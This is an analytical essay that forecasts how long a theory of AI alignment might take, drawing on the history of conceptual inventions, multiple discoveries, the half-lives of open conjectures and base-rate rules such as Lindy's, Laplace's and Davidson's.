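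In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who can predict a player's move can beat it, but a player who chooses at random with equal odds breaks even on average. In 1921 Émile Borel asked which two-player games have a safe way to mix moves like this. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that all of them do if there are finitely many moves and one player's gain is the other's loss. Few others worked on the subject until he teamed up with the economist Oskar Morgenstern around 1940. Their 1944 book founded game theory as a subject, and in 1950 John Nash extended the idea of a solution to games with any number of players, whose interests may partly agree.

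Computability theory answers a question from 1928, when David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether a procedure could decide if any given statement of elementary logic is valid. Proving that no procedure could do this required an exact definition of a procedure. Alonzo Church and his students in Princeton worked on one from about 1932. In 1936 Church and Alan Turing each proved that there is no such procedure, using different definitions that turned out to be equivalent.

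Information theory goes back to Ralph Hartley, who in 1928 measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory* (Varshney, 2004) reports that Claude Shannon developed much of the modern theory at home on nights and weekends between 1940 and 1945, and published it in 1948 only after much urging. His main theorem is that a noisy channel has a capacity, and that suitable codes can carry messages at any rate below it with as few errors as one likes. Engineers had assumed that enough noise would stop communication altogether. Mathematicians found the proofs loose, and one reviewer wondered whether Shannon's "mathematical intentions are honorable". Jacob Wolfowitz gave a stricter version of the theorem in 1957.

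Shannon also stated the first problem of provable security in cryptography. In 1949 he published a proof that a cipher hides a message completely only if the key is at least as unpredictable as the message, which makes perfect secrecy very inconvenient. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman prompted a lot of open research on practical alternatives. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined a cipher as secure against an eavesdropper with limited computing power if she can work out nothing from the coded message that she couldn't have worked out without it. They proved that anyone who broke their cipher could also solve an arithmetic problem that mathematicians considered hard.

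The last case is causal inference. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. Correlations alone don't show whether one thing causes another or only predicts it. In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright drew arrows from causes to effects and used them to calculate how much each cause contributes. Most statisticians avoided the subject until Donald Rubin and others took it up in the 1970s. In 1995 Judea Pearl published rules for predicting the effect of an intervention from such a diagram and observational data. Two teams proved in 2006 that the rules are complete, meaning that when they can't give an answer, the diagram and data don't determine one.

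| Invention | Problem stated | Several people at work | Working core | Rigorous foundation | Years from work to core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | about 370 BC | 1635 | 1684 | 1821 | 49 |
| Probability | 1494 | 1654 | 1713 | 1933 | 59 |
| Non-Euclidean geometry | about AD 150 | 1733 | 1829 | 1868 | 96 |
| Thermodynamics | 1824 | 1843 | 1850 | 1865 | 7 |
| Set theory | 1851 | 1872 | 1884 | 1908 | 12 |
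| General relativity | 1907 | 1912 | 1915 | 1952 | 3 |
| Game theory | 1921 | 1940 | 1944 | 1950 | 4 |
| Computability | 1928 | 1932 | 1936 | 1936 | 4 |
| Information theory | 1928 | 1940 | 1948 | 1957 | 8 |
| Provable security | 1949 | 1976 | 1982 | 1982 | 6 |
| Causal inference | 1921 | 1974 | 1995 | 2006 | 21 |

### Did inventions get faster?

Once several people were at work, the median invention needed 8 years to reach a working core. The next table gives the medians for all pairs of milestones, and also separates the five inventions on which sustained work began before 1900 from the six on which it began later. (Halves are rounded up.)

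| Interval | Median years | Range | Median, before 1900 | Median, after 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem stated to several people at work | 21 | 4 to about 2,000 | 160 | 16 |
| Problem stated to working core | 33 | 8 to about 2,050 | 219 | 22 |
| Problem stated to rigorous foundation | 45 | 8 to about 2,190 | 439 | 31 |
| Several people at work to working core | 8 | 3 to 96 | 49 | 5 |
| Several people at work to rigorous foundation | 32 | 4 to 279 | 135 | 14 |
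| Working core to rigorous foundation | 15 | 0 to 220 | 39 | 8 |

The median of 8 years depends heavily on when one thinks "several people" started work. Information theory could start with Hartley's 1928 paper instead of in 1940, and thermodynamics with Carnot's 1824 book instead of Joule's experiments. These two changes raise the median to 20 years. Other choices matter less. Christiaan Huygens published a short textbook on games of chance in 1657, and counting it as the working core of probability shortens that row from 59 years to 3 but lowers the median only to 7.

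The later inventions seem to have taken much less time, and some of the difference is probably real. By 1900 there were professional mathematicians, journals and research seminars, and later inventors could build on earlier inventions. Einstein needed the geometry that developed from Lobachevsky's, Shannon needed probability theory, and Turing needed Hilbert's formal logic.

Part of the trend comes from how the list was made, though. An invention can only appear in the table if somebody has finished it. If work on a theory had begun in 1974 and taken as long as probability did, its working core would arrive in 2033, so it would not be in the table yet. Historians also trace famous old subjects back to antiquity but rarely do the same for cryptography. The difference also depends on three old cases. Two other nineteenth-century inventions, thermodynamics and set theory, took 7 and 12 years,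 well within the range of 3 to 21 years for inventions after 1900.

Alignment theory has already gone longer without a working core than most of the eleven inventions took. It has gone 25 years if we count from 2001, longer than eight of them took, or 11 years if we count from 2015, longer than six took.

### Programmes that never finished

Every invention in the table succeeded and became famous, which is why it came to mind. A forecaster in the middle of one of these episodes would not have known it would succeed, and would have seen other programmes that looked just as promising.

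One case missing from the list is Leibniz's plan for a language with a symbol for every basic idea, in which people could settle disputes by calculating. He began planning it in 1666 and was still hoping for it when he died in 1716. George Boole's algebra of logic, published in 1847, achieved a small part of the plan, but the full plan is impossible because Church and Turing proved that no method of calculation can settle every question even in elementary logic.

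Hilbert's programme was much better organised. Hilbert wanted to put all of classical mathematics into formal axioms and then prove, using only the most elementary reasoning, that they never lead to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* dates the proposal from 1921 and describes significant progress during the 1920s by Ackermann, von Neumann, Paul Bernays and Jacques Herbrand. In 1929 the programme would have seemed more likely to succeed than most of the inventions in the table, because it had a clear goal, excellent people and steady results. Then in 1931 Kurt Gödel published a proof that a consistent system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The elementary reasoning Hilbert allowed is weaker than such a system, so most logicians concluded that his goal was unachievable. Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and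 Now*, agrees that nobody can carry out the original plan, but credits it with many partial successes and important advances in logic. Computability theory also grew out of the programme.

Proving that nobody can square the circle took much longer. Greek geometers in the fifth century BC wanted to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Ruler and compass can only produce lengths that are roots of such polynomials, so the construction is impossible.

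The vortex atom theory failed because it was wrong about what atoms are. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms are knotted rings of swirling motion in the ether, a fluid that physicists thought filled all of space, and that different knots form different elements. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait drew up tables of knots, and a generation of British physicists worked on the mathematics before the idea faded towards the end of the century. Tait's tables helped to start knot theory, now a branch of mathematics unrelated to the chemical elements.

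To include these four in the median, one can treat each as taking longer than any of the successes. There are then fifteen cases, and the middle one took 21 years from sustained work to a working core, compared with 8 before. Counted from the first statement of the problem, the median rises from 33 years to 74. (Leibniz worked mostly alone, so he fits the second milestone badly, but leaving him out still gives a median of 17 years for the first of these figures.)

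The choice of four failures is arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to it. Seymour Fox estimated that 40 percent of curriculum teams never finished. If research programmes failed about as often, there would be seven failures alongside the eleven successes, and the median would be 54 years. With eleven or more failures there is no median, because at least half of the programmes never succeed. Nobody keeps a register of abandoned research programmes, so the true number of failures is unknown, and it could easily be much larger than eleven.

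The length of the wait also depends on whether one wants a particular programme to succeed or would accept an answer from any approach. Vortex atoms never worked, but quantum mechanics explained the atom in the mid-1920s, almost 60 years after Thomson's proposal. Alignment theory could likewise come from a different approach if the present ones fail. If the aim itself is impossible, as Hilbert's was, switching approaches doesn't help, and people have to settle for a weaker aim.

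### Two inventors at once

If Newton had died of plague in 1665, Europe would still have had calculus from Leibniz, who reached it about ten years after him. The gap between two independent inventors is a rough measure of how much the first one mattered. Lobachevsky and Bolyai published their work on non-Euclidean geometry three years apart, and Church and Turing published theirs on computability within the same year. Von Neumann heard Gödel present his first incompleteness theorem in 1930 and soon worked out the second, but Gödel already had it. (Roughly) Daily (2025), drawing on the work of the writer Brian Potter, recounts that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray in the case of the telephone.

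The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in 1922. AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?* gives their conclusion that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on any one inventor. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes their example of the electric railway, which someone was bound to build once railways and electric motors existed, and which at least six people claimed to have built independently. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that several people would make them, so discoveries with only one discoverer need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished, and other people found them again.

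Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warns that if funders cut the number of people to avoid duplication, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

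Chance can produce multiples too. Suppose many researchers each have a small probability of making a certain discovery, and on average one of them succeeds. Then the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution, with a 37 percent chance that nobody makes the discovery, 37 percent that exactly one person does, 18 percent that two do, and 8 percent that three or more do. A list of multiples includes only discoveries made by two or more people, so it makes discovery look much more certain than it is. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Simonton reports finding in 1978 that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in Merton's list and in that of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries never get made. A year later he tested three explanations on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and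 inventors, and found the most support for chance, then the spirit of the times, then individual genius.

A newer analysis, *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), instead found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. It covered Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's later list of 1,434, and two modern datasets. This may conflict with the earlier result less than it seems to, because most multiples have only two or three discoverers, so a curve can fit most of a list and still miss the few with many. We would also expect a long tail if far more people were close to making some discoveries than others.

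Li and colleagues take their results as support for Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable. That is harder to accept, because one of their datasets counts papers as multiples if they displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later work cites them and no longer cites the earlier one. Church's and Turing's papers both displaced Gödel's, for example. But two papers can displace the same one without reporting the same discovery. The citation measure is also fragile. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that a single missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other.

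All these lists start from discoveries that had several discoverers. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from all discoveries in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. Among protein structures from 1999 to 2017, 2.9 percent had more than one independent discoverer. If someone dropped an idea and there were a 2 to 3 percent chance each year that anyone else would publish it, the odds would be slightly better than even that it would still be unpublished after 20 years.

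Important ideas attract more people. In one dataset, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy supposes, for illustration, that an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, which leaves only a 12 percent chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years. He thinks the ideas most at risk of staying undiscovered are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Viète's use of letters for known quantities would be a good example from the history of calculus.

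### Discoveries that only one person was near

Some people who want to do unusually valuable research have collected, in online discussions, discoveries that nobody else was close to making, the opposite of multiples. They reason that a researcher changes history more by making such a discovery than by winning a close race. They often mention Shannon's information theory, Einstein's general relativity, Cantor's set theory and Mendel's laws of heredity.

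Shannon's case is only half convincing. Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon’s Formula and Hartley’s Rule*, collect several other derivations from 1948 of his best-known formula, which gives the capacity of a channel as

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

where W is the bandwidth, P the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. William Tuller, for instance, reasoned that a receiver can only tell two signal levels apart if they differ by at least the size of the noise, and counted the levels. This gives nearly the same formula. A summary of Rioul's talk on Carmin.tv's *Shannon 100* puts the number of other authors at seven or more, and says that a French engineer, Jacques Laplume, published first. I'MTech's *Claude Shannon, a legacy transcending digital technology* adds that some of the rival results were inaccurate and that some drew on Shannon's earlier work.

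But only Shannon proved that codes exist which get arbitrarily close to the capacity with hardly any errors. Counting levels doesn't show this. Rioul and Magossi quote the engineer Robert McEliece, who thought the time was not ripe for information theory and that even specialists didn't at first see what Shannon's results meant. So although others found the formula around 1948, the theorem that made it important might have taken much longer without Shannon.

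The other candidates are mixed as well. Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations as Einstein in November 1915, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer, so he wasn't an independent discoverer. One participant in the discussions repeated a claim, which they admitted was hearsay, that general relativity would have had to wait until the 1970s without Einstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Zermelo's view that Cantor and Dedekind created set theory together. Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed until 1900, when several botanists found the same laws. He was more than 30 years ahead of everyone else, yet biology got the laws at about the time it would have without him.

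One of the nominations is logical induction, a method from MIRI for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published it in 2016. An admirer judged that nobody else was close to discovering it. That is plausible but hard to check, since most of the people who might have found it were in the same small circle and knew about the work.

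### What sets the date

If prerequisites set the date of an invention, more effort helps little until they are in place. Twice as many geometers in 1500 would have brought calculus closer only if some of them had worked on algebra. Once the prerequisites are in place, the invention comes quickly, and it hardly matters who makes it. Cases where several people independently made the same invention fit this account, and so does the table, where the long waits mostly came before several people had started work.

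If the invention has to wait for a rare individual, its date is close to random. Someone like Shannon may turn up next year or in 60 years, and knowing how long people have already waited does little to help predict which. Effort can still help by giving more people the chance to be that individual. Merton tried to combine the two accounts by describing a genius as the equivalent of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would between them have made the same discoveries later. Effort also helps in chance models. In the Poisson example above, doubling the number of researchers would cut the chance that nobody makes the discovery from 37 percent to 14 percent.

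When people independently invent the same thing, they usually do so less than ten years apart, after a wait of decades or centuries. This suggests that the broad idea depends on prerequisites and the exact year on chance. But this evidence comes only from inventions that somebody made, so a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the prerequisites are in place for one that nobody has made yet.

The choice of start date is a particular problem for alignment theory. People often start sustained work on a question when new tools make it look answerable, as physicists did with heat in the 1840s and cryptographers did in 1976. The 8 years in the table may therefore be short partly because they are counted from a late start. Yudkowsky and those who followed him started because they worried about what would happen without a theory, whether or not the tools existed. If the tools are still missing,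 then some of the past 25 years correspond to the long period before 1635 in the history of calculus, rather than to the 49 years after it.

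## What do statistics on open problems say about waiting times?

Mathematical conjectures are better documented than research programmes. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but haven't proved. It usually has a name and a date long before anyone settles it, so a list of conjectures can include the unsolved ones.

### A half-life of about 100 years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, put together such a list. In 2014 its researchers looked for conjectures on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. In 2020 they marked the ones whose status had changed. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) presents the results, but gives neither the number of conjectures nor a margin of error. The list itself is in a separate spreadsheet.

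Leaving out problems that are still open makes the waits look too short, since the slowest problems are the most likely to be open. To include them, AI Impacts used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians have solved three of five conjectures, after 10, 40 and 80 years, and the other two are still open after 20 and 50 years. One of the five was solved at age 10, so 80 percent lasted longer. The conjecture that has been open for 20 years counts up to that age and then drops out, because nobody knows what will happen to it. That leaves three at age 40, when one of them was solved, so the share still open is two-thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent. By age 80 only one conjecture is left, and its solution brings the share to zero. The estimated median wait is therefore 80 years, while the median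 for the three solved conjectures is 40.

In the real data, the share of conjectures still open at each age closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. The last point, at 750 years, is zero for the same reason as in the example, and the fit leaves it out because the spreadsheet function can't handle a zero.

The hazard rate is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the half-life. For a half-life of 100 years, this is about 0.7 percent a year. With that half-life, the chance that someone solves a given conjecture is 1 − 2^(−10/100), or 7 percent, within 10 years and 19 percent within 30 years. With the fitted half-life of 117 years, the chances are 6 and 16 percent.

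Bergal warns that the list contains only conjectures that people remember, which could distort the estimated half-life in either direction. The true half-life may be longer, because people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved. Or it may be shorter, because a conjecture may be famous for having taken a long time to solve, while one solved within a year never got a Wikipedia page. Recently solved conjectures are probably also easier to remember, and there are few data points at the greatest ages.

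The 2020 update may also have missed some solutions, which would make the half-life look slightly too long. Someone who looked through the data noticed that it seemed to contain no conjectures proved between 2014 and 2020. If the list had 100 open conjectures and the half-life is right, mathematicians should have solved three or four of them in those six years.

The data also cover the period before AI began solving many such problems. In July 2026, for example, AI solved one that, according to Fortune (2026), had been open since 1939.

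### What a constant hazard assumes

An exponential curve means a constant hazard rate, so a conjecture open for 200 years is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. This would be true if solving it took a single idea that somebody might have at any time.

One participant in an online discussion applied this argument to alignment. Yudkowsky had written that nobody would find a clean, simple solution in time, because even simple ideas can take decades. His example was the activation function, which turns the total input of each unit in a neural network into an output. Researchers long used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, before they moved to the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The participant replied that an idea like the ReLU has a small chance of turning up at any time, including the first day. They thought that if it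 takes decades on average and we only have years, we still have a 10 to 20 percent chance of getting it in time. The arithmetic is right, since an average wait of 30 years gives a 15 percent chance of success within five years.

Others objected that a clean solution would probably need several insights. Suppose it needs three, each of which builds on the one before and takes 10 years on average. The average total is still 30 years, but the chance of having all three within five years is only 1.4 percent. The hazard rate starts near zero and rises as the insights accumulate.

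The average hazard rate in a collection of problems can also fall with age, even if each problem's rate stays constant. Suppose half of the problems have a hazard rate of 3 percent a year and the other half 0.3 percent. The average is 1.65 percent at first. After 100 years mathematicians have solved nearly all of the easier half, and the average for the remaining problems is about 0.5 percent. The AI Impacts data don't show a fall like this. Perhaps the easiest conjectures never reached Wikipedia, or perhaps growth in the number of mathematicians made up for the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

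Someone forecasting a single problem is in a similar position, because they don't know whether it is one of the easy ones. Each year without a solution is some evidence that it isn't.

### Rules that need only the time already spent

One way to derive the Lindy rule is to assume that the present is a random moment in the total wait. A problem that has been open for t years will stay open for another s years only if less than t/(t + s) of the wait has passed. At a random moment, the probability of that is t/(t + s).

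If work on alignment theory began in 2001, t is 25. The chance that nobody finds a theory in the next 10 years is then 25/35, or 71 percent, so the chance of success is 29 percent. Over 30 years it is 55 percent. These chances of success are much higher than the 7 and 19 percent from the conjectures.

The rule assumes that people ask at a random moment in the wait, which is doubtful here. They are asking about alignment theory now because AI has become very capable. If interest in a problem tends to rise early in the wait, the rule will be too optimistic, and if interest tends to rise just before the solution, the rule will be too pessimistic.

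The blogger Scott Alexander applies the Lindy rule to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Some people believe that language models can't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual task, and that AGI will take an invention as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer dates from 2017, nine years earlier, so the rule gives an even chance of another such invention within nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/(9 + 3), or 75 percent, which leaves a 25 percent chance of getting one within three years. Alexander expects it to come sooner than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast and AI will contribute to the research.

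Alexander's list of landmarks also shows how wide these forecasts are. It has nothing between the multilayer perceptron, an early kind of neural network that he dates to 1967, and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the perceptron, the rule would have given an even chance of another landmark by 1985. It would also have given a 21 percent chance of waiting at least 34 years, which was the actual wait, so this case is only weak evidence against the rule. Alexander can also count from the last success in a series, which alignment theory has not yet had.

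Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is older and leads to almost the same answer. Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that at first every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The chance that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). Under the same assumptions, something that hasn't happened in n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next year.

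After 25 years this is 1/27, or 3.7 percent. For a forecast over 10 years, one multiplies the chances of failure in each year:

26/27 × 27/28 × ... × 35/36 = 26/36

That is 72 percent, so the chance of success is 28 percent.

This doesn't confirm the 29 percent from the Lindy rule, because the two rules differ only in the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for 10 years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have none. The other treats it as 10 one-year trials and gets 11/21, or 52 percent. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50 percent, the Lindy rule's answer. Sevilla and Erdil recommend the Lindy rule for events that haven't happened yet, but warn that it works badly when little time has passed and there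 was good reason from the start to expect a long wait.

*An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs* (Sempere, 2023) applies the rule to 206 open conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, using the age of each one to predict how many would be solved. The 90 percent ranges were 6 to 16 conjectures within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. If conjectures instead had a constant half-life of 117 years, the expected numbers would be about 4, 6 and 12. Laplace's rule predicts more solutions because it gives any conjecture less than about 170 years old a higher chance of being solved in the next year than the constant half-life does.

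Ten years of results would normally be enough to tell which model is better. But the three-year period ended around the beginning of 2026, and the longer periods will include a lot of work by AI. This affects all 206 conjectures at once, so they aren't independent tests.

### Davidson's correction

Laplace's rule is far too optimistic about new projects. For a project that has just begun (n = 0), it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent within ten. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that by this rule, the people at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research began as a field, should have expected AGI almost immediately.

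Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, fixes this by letting the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, f. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is

1/(n + 1/f)

Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2. Setting f to 1/300 is like starting with an imaginary record of one success and 299 failures, then adding the real failures. After n real failures, the chance of success within the next s trials is s/(n + 1/f + s − 1). When n is 0, there is an even chance of success within the first 1/f − 1 trials.

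A low f also makes a run of failures less informative. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who has seen no rain in 10 days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller initially put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because the traveller expected 10 dry days anyway.

The forecast then depends on f. To forecast AGI, Davidson looked for past cases that resemble it in some way. The class he considered most relevant was ambitious goals that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to reach. He listed 11 that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. That median would imply an f of 1/76, but the list leaves out failures, so his conservative estimate was 1/300, which gives a 25 percent chance of success in the first century. His optimistic estimate was 1/50.

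He used two other classes to set upper limits. Scientists are working on many technologies that could transform society, and if f were high for all of them, several would arrive every decade, which doesn't happen. Technologies that transform work and society have also been rare, so he set an upper limit of 1/130.

Davidson's last class was the AI Impacts conjectures, from which he took an f of about 1/170. He thought they had the best data of the four classes but were the least informative, because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The data also differ slightly from his formula. The annual chance of a solution is about 1/170 at every age in the AI Impacts data, while in the formula it starts at 1/170 and halves after 170 years of failure.

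Davidson settled on a range for f of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. With years counted from 1956, the central estimate gave AGI a 4 percent chance of arriving by 2036, compared with 20 percent from Laplace's rule. He called all of his arguments for f fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He also deliberately left out how close researchers seem to be to AGI, which many people consider the most important evidence.

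Another objection is that the formula assumes the same underlying chance of success every year, although AGI might require many steps. Davidson compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Those models gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his. By then, only one step might be left, as far as the forecaster knows. This defence doesn't work for someone who knows how many steps remain. Nobody knows that for alignment theory, so the objection has less force after 25 years than it had in 2001.

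The next table applies these rules to alignment theory. The row where f is 1/22 comes from the conceptual inventions, whose median wait was 21 years with four failures included. The last column counts from 2001.

| Rule | 10 years, work began 1960 | 10 years, work began 2001 | 10 years, work began 2015 | 30 years, work began 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, half-life 100 years | 7% | 7% | 7% | 19% |
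| Lindy | 13% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| Laplace, in years | 13% | 28% | 45% | 54% |
| Davidson, f = 1/22 | 10% | 18% | 24% | 39% |
| Davidson, f = 1/100 | 6% | 7% | 8% | 19% |
| Davidson, f = 1/300 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Davidson, f = 1/1000 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The Lindy and Laplace figures depend heavily on when the work began and, oddly, give a younger field a better chance of success. In Davidson's formula, the start date hardly matters if f is low, but raising f from 1/300 to 1/22 makes success within 10 years six times as likely.

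Davidson's own range may be too high for alignment theory. He chose it partly because experts agree that AGI is possible in principle, but there is no such agreement about a general theory of alignment. He also gave a 10 percent chance to AGI being impossible. A forecaster who thinks alignment theory could fail the way Hilbert's programme did should also assign a probability to that failure and reduce every figure in the table accordingly.

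### From conjectures to inventions

Bergal claims only that the conjecture data are informative to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble problems in mathematics. Unlike conjectures, conceptual inventions usually aren't posed as problems in advance. Nobody can repeat the study for inventions, because a Kaplan–Meier estimate needs a list of unfinished cases with their starting dates, and nobody can list inventions that haven't been defined yet.

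Some of the differences suggest that a half-life of 100 years is too long for inventions. Famous conjectures are famous partly because they resisted the first attempts to prove them. Six of the eleven inventions discussed earlier reached a working core within 8 years of several people starting work, but with a half-life of 100 years only 5 percent should do so. That list leaves out failures, but this explains only part of the gap. With the same half-life, even the conjectures settled within a century would have a median wait of about 42 years. The rest of the gap probably arises because the wait for an invention is counted only from when several people had started work on it.

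Inventors can also change the question, which someone trying to prove a conjecture can't do. Nash, for example, went beyond von Neumann's two-player games by using a different idea of what a solution is. Switching to an easier question would help with alignment theory only if it still led to a theory that makes AI systems safe.

Other differences suggest that a half-life of 100 years is too short. The waiting time for a conjecture starts when someone poses it, so it leaves out the work of deciding what to ask, which is a large part of mathematics. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine mathematicians taking conjectures out of a box and trying to prove them. Physics World also says that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. Alignment theory still has to work out what to ask. If finding the right statement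 has a half-life of 20 years and proving it then has a half-life of 100, the chance of finishing both within 30 years is 7 percent, compared with 19 percent for the proof alone. If both stages have a half-life of 100 years, the chance is 2 percent.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because finding the right definition can be most of the work of solving a problem. Once Church and Turing had each defined what a procedure is, they could answer Hilbert and Ackermann's question almost at once. But a problem can also be stated exactly before the concepts needed to solve it exist. Physics World gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which anyone can understand, but Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove it. Conjectures like this are probably the most similar to conceptual inventions, and they are likely to be among the slowest in the data to be resolved.

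The conjecture figures also count both proofs and disproofs as successes. By that standard, Lindemann's 1882 proof that nobody can square the circle would count as ending a wait of more than 2,000 years. A proof that no general theory of alignment is possible would also end the wait, but engineers would still not have a theory they could use.

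## Should the time be counted in years or in research effort?

A year of research in 1650 contained far less work than a year does now, because only a few dozen people in Europe worked on tangents and areas in the seventeenth century, most of them part-time, while a modern field can employ thousands. If an invention needs a fixed amount of work, a large modern field might do in a few months what took 49 years from Cavalieri to Leibniz. But extra people hardly help if it needs a fixed number of years however many people work on it.

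We can't determine from the statistics on conjectures whether to count the time in years or in research effort. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) finds that one set of conjectures is compatible with a constant 1 percent chance of a proof each year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. But the paper concludes that the data don't support a forecast, because roughly exponential growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true distribution of waiting times. If the chance of a proof stays at 1 percent a year while the number of mathematicians grows tenfold, each contributes a tenth as much as before. Either the remaining problems are harder, or the extra mathematicians mostly duplicate each other's work.

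Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have also needed substantially more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) makes the claim in its title about science and technology in general, and the number of scientists has certainly grown faster than linearly.

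### How much work was calculus?

Seventeenth-century mathematicians didn't record their hours, so any figure for the research effort behind calculus is a guess. Histories of the period name a few dozen people who worked on tangents, areas or infinite series between 1630 and 1690, and few of them did so full-time. Fermat was a judge, Huygens was also an astronomer, and Leibniz had come to Paris as a diplomat. The table gives a rough estimate with its inputs.

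| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who worked on these problems | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Years each of them was active | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Share of their time spent on the problems | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Total person-years | about 40 | about 130 | 400 |

This leaves out Viète's algebra and everyone whose work didn't survive, but even the high figure of 130 person-years is small by modern standards. Stephen McAleese estimates in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety. They put in that much work every eleven weeks. If person-years were all that mattered, 600 full-time mathematicians starting in 1630 would have invented calculus in the same time.

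### Olah's scale

Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted a diagram of how hard people think it is to make very capable AI safe, on a scale labeled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Stephen Cook posed P versus NP in 1971, and it is still an open question whether a computer can quickly find an answer to every problem for which it can quickly check one. Olah's curve for Anthropic's view is highest between steam engine and Apollo, with a second, lower peak near impossible.

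Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that his view is still close to that curve. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but he considers this weak evidence against Apollo because people can still check what these models do by reading their outputs. He expects the hard part to begin when people can no longer check models this way.

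*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum post from March 2026, gives rough estimates of the work that went into each problem on the scale. Its author got the estimates by asking language models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry through Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP | 1971–2026, unsolved | 3,000–6,000 |
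| AI safety and alignment | 2001–2026, unsolved | 3,600–27,000 |

The rows don't count quite the same thing. The steam engine row includes only people whose main job was safety, while the rocketry row includes all the work, because making a rocket safe is hard to separate from making it fly.

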